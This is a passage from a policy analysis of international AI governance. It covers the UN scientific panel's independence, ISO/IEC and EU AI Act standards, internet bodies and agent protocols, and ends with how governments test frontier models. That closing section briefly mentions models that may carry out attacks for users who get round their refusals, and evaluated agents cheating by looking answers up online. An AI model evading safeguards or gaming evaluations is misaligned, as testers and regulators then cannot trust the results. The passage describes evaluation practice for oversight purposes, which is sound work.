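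Developers know things about their models that no outside scientist does, and they may never publish the most worrying test results. But if a panel relies on data that nobody else can see, readers have to trust both the panel and the company, which can choose what to hand over. The IPCC lets authors cite material that was not published in scientific journals, provided that reviewers can obtain it. An AI panel could let a few members without ties to the company inspect the data confidentially, and then publish what they examined, what the company withheld and whether the results fit the public evidence. The panel should state that their conclusion deserves less confidence than one that anyone can check.

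### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report appeared, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that readers could not check the panel's independence from either states or industry. The researchers are at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel. They object that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of its members' interests. They also point out that it criticised companies for assessing themselves, then relied heavily on evidence from those companies and groups close to them. They do not accuse the panel of having been captured.

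They also object to how the panel handled disagreement. It presented a "broad consensus" that no member had to endorse on every point, without showing where members differed. An official who reads that the biological risk is poorly understood cannot tell whether five or 35 of the 40 experts doubt that it is serious. The IPCC deals with this partly by using terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%.

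Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish its methods and records of its deliberations, present competing views with levels of confidence, and disclose each member's interests. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding and a firm separation from the UN office that coordinates the secretariat. They ask for more disclosure than the IPCC requires, since it keeps individual declarations confidential and has a committee review them. Their complaint that the report neglects everyday harms in favour of catastrophic risk is less convincing, because the report has whole chapters on human rights, child safety and the economy. Their strongest request is that the panel show disagreement, which would take little effort. Britain's delegate had already urged the panel in February to publish how it would manage differences of opinion.

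The panel has answered part of the criticism. It states in its FAQ that members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, a point it repeated in September. The UN staff who help with drafting also report to the panel on content. The panel therefore has the final word on the text, but members can disclose their interests to the UN without the public seeing them, and these statements do not explain how the panel decides when its members disagree.

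The question came up again that month when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations had earlier counted four panel members whose main job was at a big American technology company. These ties make itemised disclosure more urgent because a government that dislikes a conclusion can now point to them instead of answering the evidence, even though they do not show that anyone changed a finding.

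### Signs that an assessment is failing

An assessment can be out of date before anyone uses it. The simplest check is to compare the date of its newest data with the date of the decision it is meant to inform. The Safety Report's half-hour figure was accurate in February 2026, but by the end of the year leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The UN panel acknowledged this problem in one case, describing some older results on AI's ability to do AI research as "a floor, not a ceiling".

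Governments may also praise a report and then ignore it, so speeches that mention the panel are weak evidence of influence. It would be stronger evidence if a regulator cited a finding when changing its testing rules, or if two rival governments stopped disputing a number. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the diplomats preparing the May 2027 meeting to base their consultations on the panel's work. If they negotiate their list of priorities without using that work, the panel will have had little effect.

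Finally, the organisers may choose members for their nationality rather than their expertise. The UN panel's limit of two members per nationality leaves at most four places for Americans and Chinese, although companies in those two countries build almost all frontier models. The UN had 65 applicants for every place, so it could still find qualified people, and some of the relevant knowledge is found outside those two countries. The panel reported, for example, that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A panel made up only of frontier-model specialists might have missed that. Signs of poor selection are chapters whose authors have never worked on the subject and chapters that specialists do not cite.

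## Writing technical standards that other countries accept

Governments that agree on the facts about a risk still have to agree on how to check that companies are dealing with it, and engineers settle the details of those checks in technical standards. If a diagnostic model makes more mistakes in Swahili than in English, for example, a regulator has to know how many cases the developer should test, what counts as a mistake and which records an auditor may see.

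The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42. Two private organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run it as part of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the Standardization Administration of China.

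### From proposal to publication

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the procedure, and the *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023) adds some rules specific to JTC 1. Countries can join a committee as participating members, which must vote, or as observers, which may comment.

A standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. Participating members have 12 weeks to vote on it, and two-thirds of those voting must approve it. In a committee with at least 17 participating members, five of the countries in favour must also name experts to do the work, so a country cannot start a project that nobody else wants to join.

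The experts then write a working draft. Their countries appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity. All members have at least eight weeks to comment on the next version, the committee draft, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The chair decides when there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important group. The chair must try to resolve such opposition but may go ahead if that fails.

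After that, every national body can vote on an enquiry draft, including those outside the committee. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If the draft passes without technical changes, ISO and IEC publish it. If it needs changes, national bodies normally vote again under the same rule on a final draft, in which only obvious errors can be corrected. A project that has not reached this last vote after 36 months lapses unless the committee gets an extension of up to a year.

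Suppose 30 participating countries vote on an enquiry draft, 21 in favour and 9 against. The 70% in favour meets the two-thirds requirement, but the 30% against exceeds the one-quarter limit, so the draft fails if nobody else votes. It can still pass if enough countries outside the committee vote in favour, because ISO includes their votes when it calculates the percentage against.

| Votes | In favour, among participating members | Against, among all votes | Result |
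|---|---|---|---|
| 21 yes, 9 no | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| The same, plus 6 yes from outside the committee | 70% | 25% | Passes |
| The same, plus 6 yes and 1 no from outside | 70% | 27% | Fails |
| 21 yes, 9 no, but 2 objectors give no technical reasons | 75% | 25% | Passes |

The draft in the last row passes because a vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments. A draft needs three votes in favour to offset each objection, so both sides have a reason to seek support from countries that took no part in the drafting.

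The committee can also revise a failed draft and vote again, or publish it as a technical specification, a less authoritative document that needs the support of only two-thirds of participating members. The 21 countries in the example could approve a technical specification without persuading anyone else. In September 2007, national bodies rejected ISO/IEC 29500, Microsoft's format for office documents. After a meeting to address the comments, they had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that the standard then passed, with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against.

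### How a voluntary text gains force

Trade law gives international standards some of their influence. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. In 2002, Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species too, as long as the label distinguished them.

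The agreement would be harder to use for AI. It covers goods but not services, so it applies to a medical scanner with a model inside but probably not to a chatbot that a hospital uses over the internet. A government can also argue that the international standard gives its citizens too little protection. The WTO has had no working appeals body since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the ruling by appealing.

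Public buyers can promote a standard without waiting for a trade dispute. If a health ministry's tender requires a certificate, suppliers without one cannot bid, even though no law requires them to have it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes procurement rules as part of a government's "power of the purse", which influences companies through incentives rather than legal compulsion. This works best for large buyers, since a supplier may ignore a small one that asks for an unusual certificate.

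EU law gives standards more force than either of these. Since 1985, EU legislators have often put only the essential requirements for a product into law and left the details to European standards bodies. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act takes this method from product safety law, unlike the EU's earlier laws on data and online platforms. The European Commission requests a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It then becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect. A company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then show for itself that it meets the requirements.

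### The AI Act's late standards

The European Commission sent its first request for standards on 22 May 2023, over a year before the AI Act became law, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The request went to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas that the standards should cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

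The work soon fell behind. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together, the European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman a year later. Companies were worried too. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), based on interviews with 23 AI providers, found that putting a single standard into practice could take 6 to 12 months, and JTC 21 was then considering about 35 standards.

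In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft standard could skip its final vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They described this as an exceptional and temporary measure in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, accepting a less polished text to have it sooner.

The first standard they finished was EN 18286, on quality management systems for companies that provide AI systems. It had a final vote after all, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert records that the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was nearly 41 months after the first request.

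Other standards are due after EN 18286. The cybersecurity standard is due in January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. The draft on logging, the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, 15 months behind schedule. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 as the planned publication date.

EU legislators responded by deferring the act's high-risk duties. For uses such as screening job applicants, the duties now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The deferral is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union cites the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, as reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

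Even the new date leaves companies little time. If the logging standard appears on time, a company that needs six months to apply it will be ready just before the deadline, and one that needs a year will be about six months late. The deferral also makes job applicants wait longer for the act's protection. But if the duties had been enforced without standards, every company would have had to work out for itself what the duties require, and large companies can better afford the lawyers for that.

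The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. Writing specifications itself would probably be faster than going through a committee, but the Commission would lose some of the engineering knowledge that companies bring to committees.

### What a management standard shows about a model

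ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in 2023, is a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. To meet it, an organisation must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An outside auditor can then certify that it does these things. The certificate shows buyers that someone is responsible when a model fails and that the company has a procedure for handling it.

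An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. The standard sets no maximum error rate and does not list abilities that a model must not have. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one's model refused nearly every request for help with a cyberattack and the other's refused only half. Each would need to have identified the risk, decided how to treat it and recorded the decision. Only testing the models would reveal the difference. A certificate may also cover only one part of a company, so buyers should check its scope.

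The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. It found basic differences in the aims of the two systems and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects many older applicants and few of them sue, the risk to the company's objectives may be small, but the harm to the applicants is still serious. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask companies to assess effects on individuals, but it leaves them much freedom in deciding how to respond.

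EN 18286 fits the act better because its drafters wrote it for that purpose. But it is also a management standard, so its presumption of conformity covers the company's quality system but not the accuracy or security of the product.

### Who shapes the texts

Each country has one vote in ISO, so the United States and China would together have only two of the 30 votes in the ballot above. They have more influence earlier, when experts propose projects and write drafts. A committee's chair has no vote and must not represent a country, but decides whether an objection is serious enough to hold up a draft. The national body that runs the committee's secretariat nominates the chair, but counting these posts by nationality can mislead. ANSI, the US national body, runs the secretariat of SC 42, yet the committee's first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei.

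China has treated AI standards as a priority from the start. It hosted SC 42's first meeting in 2018, and its 2021 national standards strategy called for China to play a larger part in international standards work and adopt more international standards as national ones. Some local governments pay companies that help write international standards. Western critics object that such payments encourage weak proposals, but the EU also funds its experts. According to the Commission's FAQ, its StandICT programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 of them. The number of proposals or experts is a measure of effort, and the wording that survives into the published text would be better evidence of influence. Outsiders can seldom trace whose wording survived, because the drafts and minutes are mostly confidential.

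In the United States, companies have traditionally led standards work, and a 1995 law directs federal agencies to use voluntary standards where practical. The Trump administration has added a more openly competitive aim. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. But a year later, as Tanner and colleagues point out, the executive order on early access to frontier models gave only a consultative role to the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

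Large companies may have more influence than most governments, because experts need time and money to attend years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few big companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not find out whom its experts worked for. The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. It added that a small-business association leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards.

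The survey weakens the claim that companies outnumber everyone else, but it does not show who has influence. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a company that can pay someone to draft full time has an advantage over a charity that sends someone to occasional meetings. The Commission had no official statistics on the experts' affiliations. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that important questions about transparency remained. The file on the European Commission's reply records that the case ended in November with no finding of maladministration. Publishing each expert's employer and clients would still be sensible, because a private committee's text acquires legal effect once the Commission cites it.

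### How far EU rules have spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules that the rest of the world follows. Companies may apply the EU's rules everywhere to avoid making two versions of a product, or other governments may copy the rules. Both happened with the EU's data protection law.

Chatham House, a British research institute, says the effect has yet to appear in AI. It argues that the EU has few frontier developers of its own, and that many governments that might have copied its approach have turned away from strict regulation or towards Washington and Beijing, where the investment is. This fairly describes the overall trend, though there has been some borrowing from the EU. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in putting extra duties on systems with a high impact on people's lives and rights.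 The deferral gives other governments another reason to wait, because they cannot yet see how the EU's high-risk rules work in practice.

EU standards could still spread without EU law. A company has little reason to run one quality system for Europe and another for Brazil, so it may apply EN 18286 everywhere. Limits on what a model may do would spread less easily, because a developer can change a model's settings for each country.

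The G7 countries could take another route. At their summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders discussed regulation over lunch with executives of AI companies. In a Brookings article in July, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued that the G7 should accept an offer of AI standards discussed around the summit, but make the standards enforceable. The G7 cannot enforce a standard itself, so each member would have to write it into its laws or tenders and pay someone to check compliance. The G7's handling of its voluntary Hiroshima code suggests why Wheeler's condition matters. Members updated the code's reporting framework in May, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts in June did not mention it.

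### How standards fail

The most common failure is publishing a standard after the technology has changed. Even at the slower of the UN panel's doubling rates, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows about 35-fold in the 36 months that ISO and IEC allow for a project. A regulator can detect this problem by checking whether the standard covers anything involved in recent incidents. Committees can reduce it by separating the parts of a standard that change slowly, such as rules on who must keep which records, from test methods that need revision every few months.

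Vague requirements are hard to notice because everyone can agree to them. A rule that companies should take "appropriate" measures gives an auditor nothing to measure. Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, tests should therefore be reproducible and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. One way to check a requirement is to have two auditors assess the same system separately. If one passes it and the other fails it, the requirement is too vague.

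Vague wording sometimes also hides a political choice. A committee that sets the acceptable rate of wrongly rejected job applicants is deciding how to balance employers' costs against applicants' rights, and engineers have no special authority to do that. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* makes the same point about the discretion that the AI Act leaves to standards bodies. It would be better if legislators set the rate and engineers specified how to measure it.

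Countries can also write rival standards. In 2003, China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own encryption method, WAPI, which foreign manufacturers could get only by working with selected Chinese companies. It suspended the requirement in 2004 after American objections, and two years later national bodies in ISO and IEC rejected WAPI in favour of the method used in Wi-Fi. Labels for AI-generated content could become a similar problem. China has had a mandatory national standard for them since September 2025, and the EU AI Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026. Companies that sell in both markets have to meet both sets of rules, and if they start making a separate version of a product for each market, it is a sign that the rules have diverged too far.

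### One common standard or compatible rules

The alternative to a single standard is regulatory interoperability, which Faveri and colleagues define as intentional overlap and consistency between different countries' rules. They count more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects and argue that companies no longer know which to follow. Google's charitable arm paid for their report, and global companies like Google would gain from simpler rules, but a small exporter with no compliance department would probably gain more.

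A common standard is cheapest for companies, because one set of tests and documents serves every market. It also gives small countries a text they could not have written themselves. But the people writing it have to settle every disagreement first, often by leaving out whatever is controversial. Any mistake in the standard also spreads to every country that adopts it.

With compatible rules, each country keeps its own law, and officials publish a table that shows which requirements match. NIST and Singapore did this in 2023 for their voluntary AI frameworks. This is quicker to arrange, but the number of tables grows quickly as more countries join. Ten countries need 45 tables if they compare their rules in pairs, but only ten if each compares its rules with one common reference. The same word can also have different meanings in different documents, as the Commission found with "risk" in ISO/IEC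 42001.

For most AI products, it is probably best for countries to share definitions, record formats and measurement methods but set their own limits. They could build on the EU's system, in which each harmonised standard that the Commission cites has an annex matching its clauses to the articles of the AI Act. Another country could write its own annex to the same standard. Kenya, for example, could accept a European record of how a developer measured a diagnostic model's errors, but set a lower maximum error rate and require the developer to repeat the measurement in Swahili.

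## Using the institutions that govern the internet

Some standards that matter for AI come from the organisations that run the internet. AI developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages, and AI agents carry out tasks for their users on other people's websites. Both rely on protocols, the rules for how computers exchange messages. These organisations kept rival countries on one network with very little treaty law, so they also interest people who want a model for governing AI as a whole.

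### Who runs what

| Body | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Writes the basic protocols for moving data between computers | Anyone can join in as an individual; chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Writes standards for web pages and browsers | Member organisations, many of them companies |
| Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) | Coordinates domain names and numerical addresses so that no two clash | A board drawn from companies, engineers and users, with governments as advisers |
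| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, writes telecoms standards and helps countries get online | 194 member states, with one vote each |
| Internet Governance Forum (IGF) | Holds discussions of internet policy under the UN | Nobody, because it takes no decisions |

Governments have argued for more than twenty years about whether this arrangement gives them too small a role. The United States and its allies defend the multistakeholder model, arguing that engineers and companies understand the network and own most of it, and that governments with more control would use that control for censorship. Russia and China prefer multilateral control. Many developing countries complain instead that a process open to everyone favours those who can afford to attend.

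The quarrel was at its worst in Dubai in 2012, when 89 states signed new telecommunications regulations and 55 did not, partly because they feared the text would extend the ITU's authority to the internet. Critics could also point out that ICANN worked under a contract with the US government. Washington let the contract expire in 2016. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, argues that critics could then no longer credibly claim that America controlled the internet. She managed the handover as a US official, so she is not a neutral judge of it.

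### What the WSIS+20 review settled

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, and its texts are still the closest thing internet governance has to a constitution. The UN finished its 20-year review of them, known as WSIS+20, in December 2025. The General Assembly adopted the resulting *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution A/RES/80/173, by consensus.

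The resolution states that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It makes the IGF a permanent UN forum with its own secretariat and asks the Secretary-General to propose a lasting way to fund it.

Developing countries also gained from the talks. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, complained that governments and companies in rich countries were increasingly making decisions that affected them. Late in the talks, negotiators discussed giving governments their own segment of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). They settled on a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders" and left the IGF to work out what that means.

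Both sides can therefore claim to have won. The RCC, a communications body of Russia and other former Soviet states, told its members that the resolution "advocates for consolidating a multilateral approach", which is nearly the opposite of what its paragraph on internet governance says. But the resolution keeps the phrase "enhanced cooperation" from Tunis, which some governments have always read as a promise of a larger role for states.

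The review's few paragraphs on AI mostly note work elsewhere in the UN and call for more training and computing power for developing countries. The review did not give the internet bodies responsibility for AI. Any authority they have over it comes from the protocols they write.

### Telling crawlers what they may use

Website owners have used a text file called robots.txt since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. It was designed for search engines, and owners can use it only to ask a crawler to fetch a page or stay away. A newspaper may want something in between, such as appearing in search results without letting anyone train a model on its articles.

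An IETF working group called AI Preferences is trying to make that possible. One of its two drafts, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, defines the terms for allowing or refusing a use. The other sets out how to attach those terms to a page. With both in place, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The newspaper puts a robots.txt file at a fixed address on its site. One line allows crawlers to fetch the articles, and a new kind of line asks them not to use the articles for training.
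2. A crawler requests this file before anything else. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch whatever it likes. If the server is down, it must assume that everything is off limits.
3. The crawler looks for rules addressed to it by name, and otherwise follows the rules for all crawlers. If two rules cover the same page, the more specific one applies.
4. The crawler fetches an article. The server can repeat the newspaper's preference in a header, a line of information sent along with the page.
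5. The crawler's owner stores the preference with its copy and leaves the article out of its training data.

The protocol does not force the owner to carry out the last step, and the newspaper cannot see whether it did. According to IETF notes from March 2026, the group is not building any means of enforcement. Law can provide some enforcement. EU copyright law lets publishers reserve their rights in machine-readable form, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to obey robots.txt.

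The working group includes representatives of both sides. Paul Keller works for Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, Martin Thomson works for Mozilla, and Gary Illyes, who co-wrote the second draft, works for Google. The group has found it hard to agree. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for both drafts, but the second had expired by July. In August, Keller and Thomson published a new version of the vocabulary, warning that it did not reflect the group's consensus. The chair says in the minutes (IETF, 2026) that the group makes progress at its special meetings but little between them.

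The group got even this far only by removing the most contentious terms, those on search and AI output, where the most money was at stake. If a search company uses one crawler for both its ordinary results and its AI-written answers, a publisher that refuses the crawler disappears from both. Separate signals would let publishers appear in one but not the other, which would weaken the search company's power over them.

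The stakes for safety are smaller, but not zero. Researchers who publish questions for testing dangerous abilities could ask developers not to train on those questions, because the test is useless on a model that has already seen them.

### Marking where content came from

Provenance marks are further along, because an industry group developed the leading method without waiting for an internet body to act. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Under its specification, a camera or image generator attaches a record of how it made the file and signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone alters the file, the signature no longer matches. Google and OpenAI back the method, and some cameras and phones use it.

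The ITU works on the same problem with ISO and IEC. Their collaboration first produced two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes, according to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). The Chinese and EU labelling rules give companies a legal reason to take an interest in this work.

A signed record can help a news agency show that a photograph is real. It is much less useful for catching fakes, because anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and most genuine pictures never had one. Signatures also raise a question of market power, because software accepts a signature only if it comes from a certificate on a trusted list, and whoever keeps the list can shut out a small camera maker or a free image tool.

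### Identifying agents and letting them communicate

Companies also moved first on agents. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models to outside tools and data, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers pass tasks to each other. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, an industry body for open-source software, with support from competitors such as OpenAI and Microsoft. Developers were already using these protocols by the time the older bodies started work on agents.

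The older standards bodies are now working on the gaps, especially identity. An IETF group is developing a way for crawlers and agents to sign their requests, so that websites can check who sent them. The W3C hosts a discussion group on agent protocols, but the group's reports are not W3C standards. At the ITU, one study group is writing standards on security threats, trust and identity management for AI agents, while another works on how agents communicate over telecoms networks. Participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for agents. An agent built to one country's standard might then be unable to book a hotel or make a payment in the other.

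A website that can identify an agent's operator can complain to the operator or block the agent if it misbehaves, but it can also block a competitor's agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying a rival. Both accusations could be true, since Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools. Identification also does little to stop an agent that is trying to break into a system, because the agent will not sign its requests unless the system refuses unsigned ones.

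### The ITU's growing role

The ITU counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. Many of them deal with telecoms matters such as using AI to run a mobile network, so the count overstates how central the ITU is. The ITU has also asked its members for more money for AI, and it helps run the secretariat of the UN's scientific panel.

In July 2026 it launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Tanner and colleagues put the commission's membership at about 44, including the leaders of Nigeria, Singapore and Estonia and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the commission gave priority to the 2.2 billion people still offline. Its *About the Commission* lists trust, access and impact as its subjects. The commission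 will meet once a year and issue non-binding "calls to action".

The Commission describes itself as multistakeholder, but the day after its first meeting more than 45 organisations and experts published an open letter asking for strong representation of civil society and academia. ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026) warns against letting only state and corporate perspectives shape AI governance. The complaint is fair, because the Commission's presidents and chief executives take part by invitation, while anyone can debate a Google engineer on the IETF's public mailing lists.

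The ITU appeals to governments with few engineers because each has one vote there, the same as the United States, and can get training as well as standards. African and Arab states both submitted proposals on the ITU's AI resolution before its four-yearly conference in Doha in November 2026, as did China, India and Vietnam jointly. Western governments have reason to be wary of ITU standards because in 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations used the ITU to propose New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols that critics said would make state control easier.

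The United States wants a strong ITU with a narrow mandate. It sponsored the Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who won a second term in Doha with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), it asked for no change to the ITU's founding texts, but it also wanted to rewrite the AI resolution. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski describes an American proposal to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Four years earlier, Canada and the United States had helped to create the resolution with *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022).

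Washington does not seem to have got all it wanted. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", international AI standards and help for developing countries among the agreed priorities. It is hard to tell whether the ban on governance work survived in some form, because the provisional text is open only to authorised ITU users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The closing announcement does not explain what happened to the ban or to rival proposals on internet addresses and domain-name security. Alexander thinks that open disputes over internet governance are fading, but the number of such proposals suggests that they have mostly moved into the drafting of resolutions.

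### How far the internet is a model for AI safety

Internet standards spread because a network gains by connecting to others. Suppose switching to a new protocol costs a country 2 units and brings it a benefit of 10 units multiplied by the share of the world that already uses it. Once that share passes one fifth, every remaining country has a reason to switch without any enforcement.

Suppose that a safety rule also costs each country 2, and that each country's compliance prevents harm worth 10, spread evenly over ten countries. If all ten comply, each is better off by 8. But a country gains only 1 from its own compliance, so it loses 1 by complying, no matter how many others comply. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a well-written protocol does not change these incentives.

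The internet has had rules of this second kind, and they have not been widely followed. Attackers can flood a victim with traffic by sending requests under a forged return address, so the replies go to the victim. The network that the attacker uses could check for forged addresses and drop the requests. The IETF has recommended this since 2000, but many networks still don't do it, because the network that checks pays for it while others benefit.

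Efforts to spread web encryption were more successful. Site owners were slow to adopt it until a non-profit organisation began giving away the necessary certificates and Google's Chrome browser started labelling unencrypted sites "not secure" in 2018. The free certificates made complying cheaper, and the label penalised sites that didn't comply. In the example above, a country would comply if refusing meant losing access to something worth more than 1.

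That approach could work for AI wherever a system has to connect to something. Banks could refuse payments from agents that have no identifiable operator, and cloud companies could ask for test results before hosting a model. It would not reach a developer that trains a dangerous model in its own data centre, or someone who runs an open-weight model offline. It also gives a lot of power to whoever controls access, as the Amazon case shows.

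The IETF's working methods are worth copying. Its drafts and mailing lists are public, so outsiders can trace who proposed which wording, which they can seldom do at ISO. It also expects working implementations from two independent teams before it grants a protocol its highest status. A body that standardised safety tests could similarly require two laboratories to get the same result when they run a test on the same model.

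Rough consensus is harder to transfer to AI. It works when everyone loses by failing to agree, as when their computers cannot exchange data. A company that already crawls the web freely loses nothing if the AI Preferences group argues for another year. The practice of releasing internet technology and fixing it later is also a poor model where the first failure could be very serious.

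## Testing frontier models and accepting each other's results

If a frontier model's first failure could be serious, someone has to test the model for dangerous abilities before it goes on sale. Few governments have the engineers, computing power and access to the model to do that. The rest have to rely on foreign tests. The usual way to arrange this is mutual recognition, an agreement between countries to accept each other's tests or certificates.

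Since 1981, an OECD decision has required member countries to accept each other's safety data on a chemical if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its rules of good laboratory practice. Each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. AI has no inspected laboratories of this kind, and governments have only begun to agree on how to run the tests.

### How a government tests a model

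To test a model, an institute needs access to it. It may get only the access a customer has, a version without the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, or a view of the model's internal workings. The less access it has, the less an institute can conclude from a reassuring result, because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out for somebody who gets round the refusals.

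The testers then choose which abilities to look for, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. They should state in advance why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the international network of AI safety institutes (NAAIMES). Some testers start from a risk model, an account of how an ability would lead to real harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has not agreed on whether testers should always use one.

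Several institutes have used Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises in which an AI agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Public tasks like these become less useful over time, because models get too good at them or have already seen them in training. The US standards agency NIST has therefore set up a platform that grades models on its own data, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

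A model may fail a task only because of how the instructions were worded, so testers try different instructions, tools and settings to draw out its abilities. If they make these adjustments on the same tasks they use for the reported score, they fit the set-up to the answers. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustment and keeping the rest for the final score. Applied strictly, this would require testers to prepare 670 to 1,000 tasks to report on 200, although large collections need a smaller share for adjustment.

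A program can check whether an agent found the hidden text. Written answers need a judge, often another language model, and people have to check a sample of its verdicts. The test report should give the margin of error, the exact version of the model tested, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. It should also mention any signs of cheating, such as looking up answers online.

The developer may respond by training the model to refuse more requests, monitoring accounts for misuse or delaying the release. American and British testers cannot order developers to take any of these steps, although the US government has used other powers to hold back some models.

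### The network and its three joint tests

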